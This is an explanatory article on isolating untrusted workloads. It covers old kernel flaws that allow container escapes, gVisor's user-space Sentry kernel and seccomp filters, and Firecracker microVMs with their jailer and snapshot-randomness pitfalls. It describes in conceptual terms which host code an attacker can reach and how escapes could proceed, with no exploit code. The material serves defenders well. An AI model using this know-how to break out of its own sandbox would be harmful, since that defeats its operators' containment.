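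Old kernel flaws can remain useful to attackers for years. CVE-2022-0492 is a missing permission check in control groups that could let a container run a program as root on the host. Kernel developers fixed it in early 2022, yet reports of attacks on it resumed in 2026. The usual attack requires a container to mount a control-group file system, which Docker's default system-call filter prevents. Docker's default AppArmor profile also denies the mount, and SELinux blocks the escape. The hosts at risk are therefore those that lack the fix and run containers without any of these protections.

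In October 2026, details of several flaws became public before any fix existed. Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which buys information about flaws and passes it to developers, sent six reports to public mailing lists as well as to the maintainers. Mascellino (2026), in *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public*, reports that five concerned the kernel and one a separate network manager. The most urgent flaw was in networking code that the Dirty Frag fix had missed, and it came with a working exploit. It again let an unprivileged user alter cached files, and the support company TuxCare used it to become root on nine versions across four distributions. Three days after the first reports went out, AlmaLinux had patched kernels in testing but not in production. The security firm Sysdig expected that restricting user namespaces would stop the exploit, but TuxCare had not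 confirmed this.

Filters can help before a patched kernel is installed because operators can change them faster than they can replace a kernel. Docker's update against Copy Fail required only restarting its engine, and Docker notes that some users had no patched kernel to install for several days. But someone has to know which feature to block, and Docker's default filter had allowed encryption sockets throughout the nine years that the flaw existed.

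### AI and the number of known flaws

AI tools are finding kernel flaws faster than people did. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of Linux, published a graph of the CVEs fixed in each release. TechSpot (2026) gives the count as around 500 per release up to version 6.19, about 1,000 for 7.0 and more than 1,500 for 7.2. Linux Pro Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* (2026) gives roughly 1,200 for 7.0 and nearly 2,000 for 7.2, based on the same graph. AI tools found most of the recent CVEs, and reports to the kernel's developers have risen from two or three a week two years ago to five to ten a day.

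Most of these CVEs are low-priority or affect obsolete drivers, so the risk of escape has not tripled or quadrupled with the count. Some of the reports led developers to delete old code, including the subsystem for ISDN, a form of digital telephone line. If AI tools find old flaws faster than developers add new ones, the kernel will eventually become safer. For example, hosts with the fix are no longer vulnerable to GhostLock, a 15-year-old flaw that Nebula's tool Vega found.

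Operators have more urgent fixes to install when more flaws allow a container escape. Suppose that four flaws a year allow an escape from a well-configured container, and that a host stays exposed for five days after each one becomes public, which is how long Red Hat's customers waited for a Copy Fail fix. If the periods don't overlap, the host is open to a published exploit for 20 days a year. With 20 such flaws a year, it would be exposed for 100 days unless its operator patched faster. These figures are only illustrative and leave out the time before disclosure, when an attacker who has found the flaw can use it against a fully patched host.

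## How gVisor puts a second kernel in user space

Even with a tight system-call filter, the host kernel still carries out every call the filter allows. gVisor instead sends a sandboxed program's system calls to an application kernel, a user-space program that implements an operating system's system calls. When the sandboxed program opens a file or starts a thread, gVisor handles the call and uses the host kernel only for what it can't do itself.

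An application kernel handles the calls it accepts itself, whereas a filter forwards them to the host kernel. It may make host calls while handling a request, but its own code determines which ones and with what arguments.

A virtual machine runs a full guest kernel, which needs virtual disks, network cards and a block of memory. gVisor has no such virtual hardware and instead runs as a process on the host, getting files and memory through ordinary system calls. For this reason, gVisor's documentation calls it a merged guest kernel and VMM.

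Google built gVisor for its own use. It had adopted containers early for its internal systems and found that it needed to make them more secure, according to Brewer (2020), in *gVisor*. Google released the code on 2 May 2018. Lacasse (2018), in *Open-sourcing gVisor, a sandboxed container runtime*, presented it as a lighter alternative to a virtual machine for sandboxing untrusted code. Google's Cloud Run and DigitalOcean's App Platform now run customers' code in gVisor. In October 2026, gVisor's *Blog* announced that the project was moving to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation.

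### The Sentry, the Gofer and runsc

gVisor's application kernel is called the Sentry. Its developers rewrote much of Linux from scratch in the programming language Go, including process and memory management, signals, file systems, networking and even namespaces. Go checks array bounds and manages memory automatically, which rules out most of the memory errors common in kernels written in C. Programmers can switch these checks off where they need to. gVisor's *Security Model* confines such code to files whose names end in "unsafe.go", so that reviewers can find it, and bans C code from the Sentry altogether.

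Each sandbox has its own Sentry. In Kubernetes a sandbox usually holds a pod, which is a group of containers that run together, so the containers in a pod share one Sentry. This recreates the shared-kernel problem within the pod, since a flaw in the Sentry could let one container attack the others.

A helper process, the Gofer, gives the Sentry access to files. *Faster filesystem access with Directfs* (Ranjan, 2023) traces it to Google's internal services, which kept files on remote systems that required credentials. Because the Sentry runs so close to untrusted code, Google assumed an attacker might take it over, so a trusted process outside the sandbox held the credentials and fetched files on request. The public version of gVisor kept this arrangement for files on the host's disk, with one Gofer for each container. The Gofer has its own seccomp filter in case an attacker compromises it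 too (gVisor, *package filter*, 2025).

Container tools start gVisor through runsc, short for "run Sandboxed Container". It follows the same industry standard as runc, so an operator can configure Docker or Kubernetes to use runsc instead of runc and keep the same container images. runsc needs administrator privilege to set up the sandbox's network, but it restarts itself without that privilege before any untrusted code runs.

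A user can check which kernel is handling a container's system calls by running dmesg, which prints the kernel's log. In ordinary containers, this log has helped attackers find the host kernel's address in memory. In gVisor, the Sentry generates a fictitious log with lines such as "Committing treasure map to memory".

### How a system call reaches the Sentry

A system-call instruction normally transfers control directly to the host kernel. gVisor uses a component called a platform to redirect each call to the Sentry. The platform also has to catch page faults, which occur when a program tries to access memory in a way that its page tables don't currently allow.

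According to gVisor's *Platform Portability* (2020), there were two platforms at the time, ptrace and KVM. ptrace is the Linux feature that debuggers use to control other programs. Older sandboxes used it to inspect each system call and then let the host kernel carry it out, but another thread could change the arguments after the check. With gVisor, the host kernel stopped the program and returned control to the Sentry, which did the work and put the result in the program's registers. This avoided the race because the host kernel never completed the call. The ptrace platform worked on almost any Linux machine but made every system call slow.

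Systrap replaced ptrace as the default in mid-2023. It uses a seccomp filter to catch system calls rather than to choose between them. According to gVisor's *The systrap platform*, the filter's return value makes the kernel skip the call and send the calling thread a SIGSYS signal. A signal interrupts a thread and makes it run a function called a handler. gVisor places its own handler in the workload's process. The handler copies the call's details into memory that the process shares with the Sentry and notifies the Sentry to handle the call.

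Bogomolov (2023), in *Releasing Systrap*, explains how gVisor then avoids most of these signals. Programs on x86 processors commonly make a system call with a five-byte instruction that loads the call's number and a two-byte instruction that enters the kernel. Their seven bytes are just enough room for a jump instruction. Once the handler has detected this pattern, gVisor overwrites it with a jump to code that contacts the Sentry directly. The jump encodes the call's number. The filter stays in place, so calls made in other ways still trigger the signal. The shortcut was not available on ARM processors when Systrap came out.

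The KVM platform uses the processor's virtualization features to catch system calls and page faults. The workload runs in user mode inside a virtual machine, and the Sentry acts as both guest kernel and VMM. gVisor's *Platform Guide* recommends KVM for physical machines, where it usually performs best. Systrap suits most cloud customers better because they rent virtual machines, and running one virtual machine inside another is slow and not always allowed by the provider. The guide lists ptrace as unsupported and due for removal.

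gVisor differs from an ordinary virtual machine even on the KVM platform. It emulates no disk or network card and doesn't boot a copy of Linux. The sandbox can take memory from the host and return it as a process does, instead of setting aside a fixed amount. On either platform, the Sentry makes a system call to read a file from the host.

*Security Model* warns against assuming that virtualization hardware makes a sandbox safer, since much depends on the software behind it. The choice of platform still affects which host code an attacker can reach, because the KVM platform depends on KVM, while Systrap depends on seccomp, signals and the part of ptrace that it still uses to start the workload's threads.

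### Asking for a process number

The getpid system call returns the calling process's ID. Under Systrap, the first such call from a given place in a program enters the host kernel, which runs the filter and sends SIGSYS instead of carrying out the call. gVisor's handler passes the request to the Sentry, which finds the caller in its table of the sandbox's processes and returns its ID, say 7. The program then continues as if Linux had handled the call.

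That process ID identifies the process only inside the sandbox. According to gVisor's documentation, sandboxed processes do not appear on the host in top, a command that lists running processes. The host kernel caught the call and delivered a signal, but it never ran its own getpid code.

Some requests depend on the host even when all the data is inside the sandbox. If one sandboxed process reads from a pipe that another hasn't written to yet, the reader must wait. The Sentry implements the pipe, so the read itself doesn't reach the host, but the Go runtime beneath the Sentry may call the host's futex to put a thread to sleep.

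### Opening a file

When a program opens /data/input.csv, the Sentry receives the openat call in the same way, but the file is on the host. In gVisor's original design, the Sentry had no permission to open the file, so it sent a request to the Gofer, which had access only to the container's files. The Gofer checked the request, opened the file and could pass back a file descriptor. According to Google Cloud, the Sentry went through the Gofer to open a file, create one or look up its details, and could then read and write directly on the host.

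These exchanges slowed down programs that use many files. Since June 2023, gVisor has defaulted to directfs, which lets the Sentry access files directly. When the sandbox starts, the Gofer gives the Sentry a file descriptor for each of the container's mount points. To open input.csv, the Sentry calls openat on the host itself, starting from one of these descriptors.

The host kernel therefore has to process a file path again, and the Sentry's seccomp filter can't read that path. The filter can check the call's flags, so it requires O_NOFOLLOW, which makes the call fail if the path ends in a symbolic link (a file that redirects to another path). Without this rule, a malicious program could create a link in the container and try to use it to reach a file elsewhere.

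With directfs, mount isolation also has to keep the Sentry out of the host's files. The Sentry's mount namespace is empty, and the Sentry can't use ".." to climb from the container's files into the host's. Ranjan acknowledges that directfs relies less on the filter and more on Linux's file-system isolation. Directfs also requires giving the Sentry the Gofer's privileges, including the power to override file permissions.

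An operator can restore the stricter design by turning directfs off, though this reduces speed somewhat. When gVisor's developers (2019) wrote that the Sentry could not even open a file, that was true of every sandbox. It is now true only of sandboxes with directfs turned off.

gVisor's *Filesystem* describes another option for files that don't change. The operator packs them into a single disk image in a read-only format called EROFS, and the Sentry maps the whole image into its memory. The Sentry can then find and read input.csv without a system call to the host, because it has its own code for the format.

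### Connecting to a network

The Sentry includes a network stack called Netstack, also written in Go. When a program opens an internet connection, the Sentry creates the socket inside the sandbox. Netstack then runs the network protocols and exchanges packets with a virtual network device on the host. This takes at most three kinds of host system call, according to gVisor (2020), and none of them creates a socket.

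Netstack therefore keeps the workload from reaching a large part of the host kernel. The Copy Fail exploit, for example, began by requesting an encryption socket from the kernel. In gVisor that request would go to the Sentry, which is not allowed to create any socket on the host with default networking. The exploit could not directly reach the flawed module.

Applications that need faster networking can use the host's network stack instead. The operator has to turn this on, and the Sentry's filter must then permit host sockets. The workload's network requests again lead to the host kernel's networking code, where Dirty Frag and Fragnesia were found.

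### The two barriers

gVisor's security claim assumes that an attacker may defeat the Sentry. To reach the host, the attacker must first exploit a flaw in the Sentry and take control of its process. The attacker must then exploit the host kernel using only the system calls that the Sentry's own filter permits. gVisor's documentation points out that the Sentry and Linux share no code, so a bug in one is unlikely to exist in the other.

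gVisor also makes a tight filter practical for services that run whatever customers upload, because the program that faces the host kernel is always the Sentry. Its developers know which calls it needs, and the same filter works whether the customer's code is a database or a compiler.

*Optimizing seccomp usage in gVisor* (Perot, 2024) describes how the Sentry builds this filter each time it starts. The rules depend on the platform and on which options the operator has turned on, and many of them check arguments as well as call numbers. For example, fcntl can perform many operations on an open file, but the filter accepts only three. The Sentry calls futex far more often than any other system call, to coordinate its own threads. Futex also has many operations, but the filter allows only waiting and waking. An attacker who controlled the Sentry could still exploit a host kernel flaw in either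 of those two operations.

gVisor's documentation gives no single current number of permitted calls, because the total changes with the settings. The full list is in the source code, in gVisor's *package config*. *Security Model* describes the main kinds, which include copying and closing file descriptors, synchronization, timers and signals. In 2019 the developers did publish a count. The Sentry needed 53 host calls without networking and another 15 with it, or 68 in total, at a time when Linux had about 350. If the Sentry tried any other call, the kernel killed the sandbox.

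The figure of 68 is out of date because directfs has added openat, mkdirat and other file calls to the default filter. It still shows roughly how few calls the filter allows, since even Sysverify's filters for single programs allowed more on average.

Some attacks on the host kernel can bypass the Sentry because the workload's instructions run directly on the processor and the host handles some of the events they cause. *Security Model* gives the example of POPSS, a flaw that an attacker could exploit by running certain instructions, without any particular system call. The flaw also affected the Xen hypervisor, which runs virtual machines. A workload might also be able to directly reach a bug in the code that Systrap or KVM uses to catch system calls.

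Graphics processors are another exception. A program controls a GPU by sending commands to its driver, which is part of the host kernel and which the Sentry doesn't replace. gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents* states that gVisor relays driver operations to the host, and Perot lists GPU support among the features that need a looser filter. A workload with a GPU can therefore send input to complex host code that a workload without one can't reach.

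### What the security model excludes

gVisor does not claim to stop hardware side channels such as Spectre, in which a program infers secret data from the way the processor behaves. The attack consists of ordinary calculation and memory access, and the Sentry sees only system calls and page faults. Protection has to come from the processor and the host kernel. The same applies to virtual machines, whose guests also run directly on the processor.

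gVisor also doesn't prevent a workload from using up the host's memory or processor time. The host's control groups still have to limit both, so the operator has to place the whole sandbox in a group with limits. The sandboxed program can't change those limits because it can manage only the Sentry's version of control groups.

Attackers may also bypass the sandbox. A bug in containerd, a program that manages containers for Docker and Kubernetes, could cause it to start a container without gVisor. If the host runs a vulnerable network service and the sandbox can connect to it, an attacker can exploit that service without exploiting a bug in either kernel. The operator has to block such connections with network rules.

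### What doesn't run in gVisor

Because the Sentry doesn't pass ordinary calls through, a workload generally can't use a Linux feature until gVisor's developers write their own version of it. The Sentry supported about 200 system calls at its release in 2018 and 237 in 2019. By March 2026, gVisor's compatibility table for 64-bit x86 processors listed 274 of 350 calls as fully or partly implemented. The table for 64-bit ARM listed 250 of 294 in July.

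The count of 76 missing x86 calls overstates the gap between gVisor and Linux. Several are obsolete, and Linux itself never implemented a few of them. Others load kernel modules, restart the machine or set its clock, which a container normally has no permission to do. But gVisor only partially implements some of the 274 calls it supports. For instance, mincore is meant to tell a program which of its pages are in physical memory, but gVisor's version always reports that all of them are.

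Some of the gaps listed in that table and in gVisor's *Applications* do affect real software:

| Missing or limited feature | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Performance counters (perf_event_open) | Profilers that rely on them don't work |
| POSIX message queues | A program can open a queue but can't send or receive messages |
| File-change notifications (inotify) | A program watching a shared directory misses changes that the host makes |
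| Writing mapped files to disk (msync) | A crash may lose data that the program tried to save |
| Resource limits inside the sandbox | One process can take memory or processor time that another needs |
| File systems on block devices | The workload can't mount a disk, so the host must mount it first |
| Special hardware | Most custom devices don't work, apart from Nvidia GPUs and Google's TPUs |
| KVM inside the sandbox | The workload can't use KVM to run its own virtual machines |

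A missing system call doesn't always break a program. gVisor disables io_uring by default, but most language runtimes and libraries check whether it is available and use older calls if it isn't. Disabling it also keeps workloads away from the host's io_uring code, which researchers in Google's bug bounty programme often target.

The largest published comparison comes from Tencent, which uses gVisor to train AI agents that write and test code. *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026) reports the results of running 74,379 test cases from ten collections of software projects, once with runc and once with gVisor. With runc, 86.78% passed. With gVisor, 85.18% passed at first and 86.91% passed after engineers fixed the problems they found. The runc result is a necessary baseline because about 13% of the cases failed even on ordinary Linux.

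The final averages are almost equal partly because differences cancel out. Compared with runc, about 90 fewer cases passed with gVisor in three of the collections, and about 190 more passed in four others. gVisor is unlikely to run Linux software more correctly than Linux does, so unreliable tests or differences in setup probably explain most of the extra passes. They could also hide some remaining faults in gVisor. The results are still good evidence that common development tools work under gVisor, though they don't cover GPUs or unusual hardware.

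Small differences from Linux caused some of the failures. gVisor had not implemented copy_file_range, which copies data between files, so 16 tests of the file-sharing program Syncthing failed. Other programs looked for files under /proc, where Linux publishes information about the system, and took the wrong code path when the files weren't there. An error in gVisor's version of poll, which waits for activity on files and connections, made the terminal program tmux use 96.6% of a processor core while idle, compared with close to zero under runc.

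A program can also fail in gVisor even when the Sentry behaves correctly. One Android project's build deleted a directory while another part of the build was still writing to it. gVisor's slower system calls made the collision more likely, but the build also failed in five of seven runs with runc. Running the two steps one after the other fixed the problem.

gVisor's developers have since added support for much larger systems. In September 2026 they announced that it could run systemd, the program that starts and manages services on most Linux distributions, and full desktop software such as GNOME. Their demonstration reported its kernel version as 4.19, which dates from 2018 on Linux, so programs that insist on a newer kernel may refuse to start.

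## How Firecracker gives each workload its own kernel

A virtual machine avoids gVisor's compatibility gaps because it can run Linux as its guest kernel. But an ordinary virtual machine emulates a whole computer, which takes a large VMM and a lot of memory.

A microVM is a virtual machine with very few emulated devices, built to start fast and use little memory. A general-purpose virtual machine imitates a PC closely enough to run Windows, while a microVM runs only kernels that can work with only a few simple virtual devices, which in practice nearly always means Linux. The processor isolates the guest the same way in both. *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM for Serverless Cloud Platforms* (Weissman, Tiemann and colleagues, 2023) describes microVMs as offering the usual isolation guarantees with much less support for devices and operating systems.

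Amazon Web Services (AWS) released Firecracker, a VMM for microVMs, as open source in November 2018. Each Firecracker process runs exactly one microVM. AWS uses Firecracker for Lambda, which handles more than 15 trillion requests a month, according to AWS's *Run isolated sandboxes with full lifecycle control*.

### Why Amazon built it

Lambda, which AWS launched in 2014, runs a customer's function whenever a request comes in, so the customer has no server to manage. AWS's *Firecracker* (2018) explains that Lambda at first gave each customer dedicated virtual machines from EC2, AWS's rental service. *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* (Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift, 2020) reports that the functions ran in containers inside those machines, so a kernel flaw could expose a customer's functions only to each other. Microsoft's Azure ran functions from several customers in containers on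 one kernel, where the same flaw could expose one customer to another.

Dedicated machines were safe but wasteful, because functions are typically small and short-lived, and no other customer could use the spare memory. *Lightweight Virtualization for Serverless Applications* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a server with 384 GB of memory and Lambda's smallest function, which has 128 MB. Going by memory alone, the server could hold 3,072 of these functions. Amazon wanted to run thousands of functions from different customers on one machine, and to promise them more memory and processor time in total than the machine had, since few would use their full share at once.

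The same engineers found that QEMU's overhead left room for too few virtual machines. Containers fell short on both isolation and compatibility. Lambda's customers upload arbitrary Linux programs, and a system-call filter tight enough to protect the kernel would break some of them.

When Firecracker's developers turned off hyperthreading, which lets one processor core run two threads at once, they exposed two bugs in a popular Apache networking library and one in Amazon's own code. They thought rewriting parts of the operating system would have caused even more trouble. This counts against gVisor's approach, which involves such rewriting, although Tencent's later test results suggest that gVisor's developers have fixed most of the compatibility problems with common development tools.

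### Guest mode and the run loop

Firecracker creates a virtual machine by making ioctl calls to KVM. According to *The Definitive KVM (Kernel-based Virtual Machine) API Documentation*, a new machine starts with no memory or virtual processors. Firecracker, as the VMM, adds both.

Processors with virtualization features have a guest mode. On x86, guest mode has its own ring 0, where the guest kernel runs, and its own ring 3, where the guest's programs run. When a guest program makes a system call, the processor switches from the guest's ring 3 to its ring 0 without leaving guest mode, and neither KVM nor Firecracker takes part.

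Each virtual processor is a thread in the Firecracker process. To run guest code, the thread makes the KVM_RUN ioctl call, and KVM switches the real processor to guest mode. The guest's instructions then run directly on the hardware until a VM exit, which occurs when the guest tries something that guest mode prohibits or when the host needs the processor back.

After an exit, KVM looks up the cause. If KVM can handle the event itself, it does so and returns the processor to guest mode. Otherwise, it records the cause in `exit_reason`, a field in memory it shares with Firecracker, and KVM_RUN returns control to Firecracker. Firecracker does what the event requires and calls KVM_RUN again, and this loop repeats for as long as the virtual processor runs.

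Virtual processors are ordinary threads, so the host kernel divides processor time among microVMs as it does among other processes. Amazon therefore didn't have to write its own scheduler.

### The second layer of address translation

The guest kernel manages its own page tables. On a physical machine, an attacker who controlled the kernel could use them to reach all of memory. In a virtual machine, the guest's tables map only to guest-physical addresses. Through second-level address translation, the processor translates these again using a second set of tables that KVM controls.

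Suppose a microVM has 512 MB of memory, or 131,072 pages of 4 KB each. Firecracker sets aside that much of its own address space and has KVM present it to the guest as pages 0 to 131,071. When a program in the guest reads a variable, the guest's page tables might map the variable's address to guest page 1,025, and KVM's tables might map that page to page 2,228,250 of the host's physical memory. The guest kernel can change the first mapping but not the second. If it maps an address to page 131,072, just past the end of its memory, and a program uses that address, the processor finds no translation for the page in KVM's tables and exits to KVM.

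An attacker who uses a flaw such as Copy Fail to become root in a guest and then takes over the guest kernel can still address only that guest's memory. Weissman and colleagues note that Amazon's threat model for Firecracker assumes an attacker has already compromised the guest kernel.

The guest's memory is part of Firecracker's address space, so Firecracker can read and write all of it, but the guest cannot address the rest of Firecracker's memory.

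A missing translation is not always an error. The host often supplies a page of memory only when the guest first uses it, and KVM fills in the table at that point. Firecracker also gives its devices addresses that have no memory behind them, so that any attempt to use a device causes an exit. KVM handles most exits itself and leaves those that involve devices to the VMM, with a few exceptions such as timers:

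| Event in the guest | What handles it |
|---|---|
| A program makes a system call | The guest kernel, without an exit |
| A program uses an address that the guest's own tables don't map | The guest kernel, normally without an exit |
| The guest uses a page of its memory for the first time | KVM, which finds a page on the host |
| The guest sets a timer or configures its interrupt controller | KVM, or the processor itself on newer hardware |
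| The guest has a disk or network request ready | KVM, which passes it to Firecracker |
| The guest prints a character on its console | Firecracker |

### A small set of devices

The guest can send input to every device a VMM emulates, so each device adds to the attack surface. AWS listed six devices for Firecracker's first release: a network card, a disk, a timer, a clock, a text console and part of a keyboard. *Study of Firecracker MicroVM* (Jain, 2020) also lists a virtual socket, which lets programs in the guest exchange data with programs on the host. The keyboard is used only to reset or shut down the machine. Firecracker had no power management for guests, so the guest's reboot command sends a reset request to the emulated keyboard controller, and Firecracker then shuts the machine down.

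QEMU can emulate most of the hardware found in a PC. Firecracker left out USB, displays, speakers and microphones because cloud functions don't use them. AWS's *Announcing the Firecracker Open Source Technology* adds that Firecracker didn't support graphics processors or give guests direct control of physical devices. The first versions also had no BIOS (the built-in software that starts a PC) or PCI bus (the standard connection for expansion cards).

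Firecracker has no BIOS, so it starts the guest kernel itself. An operator sends it a few requests through a local socket, specifying the number of processors, the amount of memory, a kernel file and a disk image. Firecracker copies the uncompressed kernel into the guest's memory and starts the virtual processor at the kernel's 64-bit entry point. It also needs no boot loader and doesn't have to decompress the kernel, which helps explain how a microVM could start in about an eighth of a second when Firecracker was released.

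The network card, disk and virtual socket all use virtio. Virtio drivers are written for simulated devices, so the VMM doesn't have to reproduce the registers and quirks that a real disk controller's driver relies on. The guest can put its requests in a queue in shared memory and notify the VMM.

Firecracker gives its guests disks but no shared directories. The guest kernel processes file names, links and permissions itself and requests only numbered blocks from the host. If directories were shared, software on the host would have to process this information from the guest, as gVisor's Gofer does. Jain suggests adding shared directories through virtio-fs, an interface that would be faster than the alternatives, but says it needs more security research first.

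These omissions made the VMM much smaller. Amazon started from crosvm, Google's VMM, and removed more than half of its code. Amazon Science counted 50,000 lines in the result, 96% fewer than in QEMU. The percentage exaggerates the difference somewhat, because QEMU's source supports many types of processor and a given build uses only part of that code. Neither count includes KVM, which both programs depend on.

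Amazon wrote Firecracker in Rust. Like Go, and unlike the C used for most of QEMU, Rust prevents most memory errors. But its compiler can't check all of a VMM's code, because some of that code must handle raw guest memory in sections marked "unsafe". Weissman and colleagues cite CVE-2019-18960, a security flaw in an early version of Firecracker, as a reason not to assume that a small Rust program is free of security flaws.

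### One disk write

Suppose a program in a microVM adds a line to /data/output.csv and then calls fsync to send the file's changes to disk. The write call only copies the line into the guest kernel's page cache, so it needn't involve the host.

When the program calls fsync, the guest kernel's file system works out where the data belongs on the virtual disk, say at sector 81,920. The guest's virtio driver then prepares a request containing the operation type, the sector number, and the addresses in guest memory of the data and the byte where the result will go. The driver adds the request to a virtqueue, a ring-shaped list in guest memory, and writes to the disk's notification register.

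That write causes a VM exit. Firecracker registered the address with KVM in advance, so KVM can wake Firecracker's VMM thread and let the virtual processor carry on in the meantime. The VMM thread reads the request from the virtqueue. A hostile guest could have put anything there, so Firecracker has to check that the data lies within the guest's memory and that the sector exists on the disk. It may also delay the request, because an operator can limit the bandwidth and operations per second of each disk and network card.

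The virtual disk is a file on the host. Firecracker multiplies the sector number by the sector size to find the position in that file:

81,920 × 512 bytes = 41,943,040 bytes.

Firecracker then writes the data to the disk's backing file on the host with an ordinary system call. When the call returns, Firecracker sets the result byte to "success", marks the request as finished and has KVM send the guest an interrupt. The guest kernel wakes the program that called fsync, and fsync returns. Depending on the disk's settings, the data may still be in the host's page cache rather than on the physical disk.

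The guest controlled the position, length and content of the write but supplied no path and opened no file on the host. The host's file-system code still ran, so that code remains part of the trusted computing base.

Network traffic takes a similar route. The guest kernel runs the network protocols, and Firecracker copies finished packets to a virtual network interface on the host. A flaw in the guest's TCP code therefore exposes the guest, although the host kernel still forwards the packets.

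Many virtual machines use a faster route called vhost, in which the host kernel processes the virtqueues. Jain notes that Firecracker doesn't use vhost and that its input and output are slower as a result. Without vhost, though, the code that interprets a hostile guest's requests runs in a user-space process, which the operator can confine.

### The jailer

An attacker who found a bug in that code could take over the Firecracker process. The jailer, a separate program that starts Firecracker, uses the same Linux features as a container to limit what the attacker would gain.

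An older version of Firecracker's documentation describes the steps:

1. The jailer starts as root and closes the file descriptors it inherited, apart from standard input, output and error.
2. It creates a directory for this one microVM and copies the Firecracker program into it.
3. It places itself in a control group and applies any limits the operator has set.
4. It enters a new mount namespace, makes the directory its root and detaches the host's directory tree.
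5. It creates two device files in the directory, one for KVM and one for virtual network interfaces.
6. It joins a separate network namespace if the operator has named one.
7. It switches to an unprivileged user and calls execve to start Firecracker.

Firecracker installs its own seccomp filter just before the guest's first instruction runs. It has finished most of its setup by then, so the filter doesn't need to permit system calls used only for that work. Anjali and colleagues counted 36 permitted system calls in the version they tested in 2020, fewer than gVisor's Sentry needed at the time. Firecracker's filter could also check the calls' arguments. A filter this strict is practical because, like the Sentry's, it has to fit only one program.

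The strength of the jail depends partly on the operator. Separate network and process-number namespaces are optional, and Weissman and colleagues found that Firecracker comes with no particular control-group limits. The operator must also copy or link the disk image and kernel into the jail, and an attacker could reach anything else left there. Firecracker can also run without the jailer, as AWS ran it in its introductory examples, though AWS pointed operators to the jailer for production.

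These features are a container's main barrier, but in Firecracker they are a second barrier that matters only after an attacker has broken out of the virtual machine into the VMM. To get out of the jail, the attacker would then need a host kernel flaw that the permitted system calls can reach, or a mistake in the jail itself. But KVM is part of the host kernel and handles many VM exits without involving Firecracker, so an attacker who gained control of the kernel through a KVM flaw would bypass the jail.

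### Snapshots and duplicated randomness

When a function starts, the customer's code must load its libraries and prepare its data, which often takes longer than booting the microVM. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (Brooker, Graf and colleagues, 2021) cites measurements in which this work took between 25% and 95% of the total start-up time. A snapshot lets an operator do the work once. Firecracker pauses a microVM that is ready for use and saves its memory and the state of its processors and devices. A new Firecracker process can later load the snapshot, typically within milliseconds, and the guest resumes where it paused.

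An operator can start many microVMs from the same snapshot. In June 2026, AWS (2026) launched Lambda MicroVMs, a service that starts microVMs this way to run code from users or AI. Each snapshot contains the memory of every running process, the disk and any open network connections, according to AWS's *Working with snapshots*.

These copies, or clones, also share any values that were supposed to be unique. Most programs get random numbers from a generator, an algorithm that computes an unpredictable sequence from a secret starting value called the seed. If two clones resume with the same generator state and nothing adds fresh randomness, they produce the same numbers. Both might then assign the same ID to different database records or create the same encryption key.

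Repeated values can also break encryption when the key is meant to be shared. In counter mode, a common way to encrypt data, the sender uses the key and a number called a nonce to generate a stream of bits K. It combines the stream with the message M by exclusive or, written ⊕, to get the ciphertext C = M ⊕ K. If two clones encrypt different messages with the same key and nonce, K is the same for both and cancels out:

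C₁ ⊕ C₂ = (M₁ ⊕ K) ⊕ (M₂ ⊕ K) = M₁ ⊕ M₂.

If counter mode encrypts two messages with the same key and nonce, an eavesdropper who knows or guesses one message can calculate the other without the key. For one widely used version of counter mode, NIST allows at most a 2⁻³² chance of such a repeat, or about one in 4.3 billion. A repeat is almost certain between two microVM clones that draw their nonces from the same generator state.

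Many programs have their own random number generator, which they seed from the kernel at startup and then use without getting new seeds from it, so reseeding the guest kernel is not enough. Brooker and colleagues point out that the system can still be insecure when the provider correctly reseeds the kernel and the customer correctly uses a secure generator.

They proposed two changes to Linux. One would let a program mark the memory that holds its generator's state, so that the kernel erases it before a snapshot and the program can detect that it must reseed afterwards. The other would add a counter that increases whenever a machine resumes from a snapshot. Donenfeld (2022) wrote that Amazon's work seemed to have stalled, and offered a simpler patch that reseeds only the kernel's generator. It relies on VMGenID, a virtual device that gives the guest a new 128-bit random number after each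 restore. Linux adopted VMGenID support that year, but other generators and stored IDs stayed identical across machines restored from the same snapshot, according to *#snapsafe* (Linux Plumbers Conference, 2022).

Firecracker added VMGenID to x86 microVMs in version 1.8.0. Its protection has a short gap, which AWS's *#SNAPSAFETY* (2024) calls "slightly racy", because the guest kernel reseeds only when it processes the notification. A program could request a random number just before then. Even so, two clones wouldn't necessarily get the same number, because the kernel also mixes in timing data and, on many processors, output from a hardware generator. According to Firecracker's documentation, however, this may not make the clones different enough.

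AWS's instructions for Lambda MicroVMs still require customers to create IDs and secrets after a microVM starts, and to use an AWS-patched version of OpenSSL, a common encryption library. Software that doesn't follow these rules may appear to work normally, because a repeated key looks as random as any other.

The harm from duplication depends on who receives the clones. If they all belong to one customer, that customer's encryption may fail, but other tenants learn nothing directly. If an operator starts microVMs for different tenants from one snapshot, a tenant could read secrets in its own copy that other tenants also use. All the clones would also have the guest kernel at the same address, which undoes much of KASLR's benefit inside the guest.

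Snapshots also complicate patching, because a restored guest resumes the kernel that was running when Firecracker took the snapshot, including any flaws that developers have fixed since then. To apply those fixes, the operator has to boot a patched kernel and take a new snapshot.

### Kata Containers

Firecracker starts virtual machines from kernel files and disk images, while Docker and Kubernetes start containers from container images. Kata Containers, an open-source container runtime, connects the two. It replaces runc, as gVisor's runsc does, but starts a virtual machine for each pod.

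When Kubernetes asks for a pod, Kata starts a VMM with a guest kernel and a small system image. An agent, a helper program inside the guest, receives instructions from the host and starts the pod's containers. The guest kernel confines these containers with its own namespaces and control groups. As with the Sentry, a flaw in this shared kernel can expose the pod's containers to one another, but not directly to other pods.

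Kata can use several VMMs, including QEMU, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor, so knowing that an operator uses Kata isn't enough to identify the VMM that separates its tenants. QEMU supports more hardware, while Firecracker has less code for a guest to attack. With QEMU, Kata can give a container its files by sharing a host directory with the guest. Firecracker doesn't support shared directories, so the host has to supply the files as a virtual disk.

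Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor both use rust-vmm, a set of Rust components developed by Amazon, Google, Intel and Red Hat. This saves each project from writing and reviewing the same code, but a flaw in a shared component could affect both VMMs.

Containers can also run in Firecracker without Kata. AWS built a prototype that let containerd start containers in Firecracker directly, and fc-cri, a smaller project that supports only Firecracker, is designed to use less memory than Kata. All of these tools need a host with KVM, which means a physical server or a rented virtual machine that can run other virtual machines.

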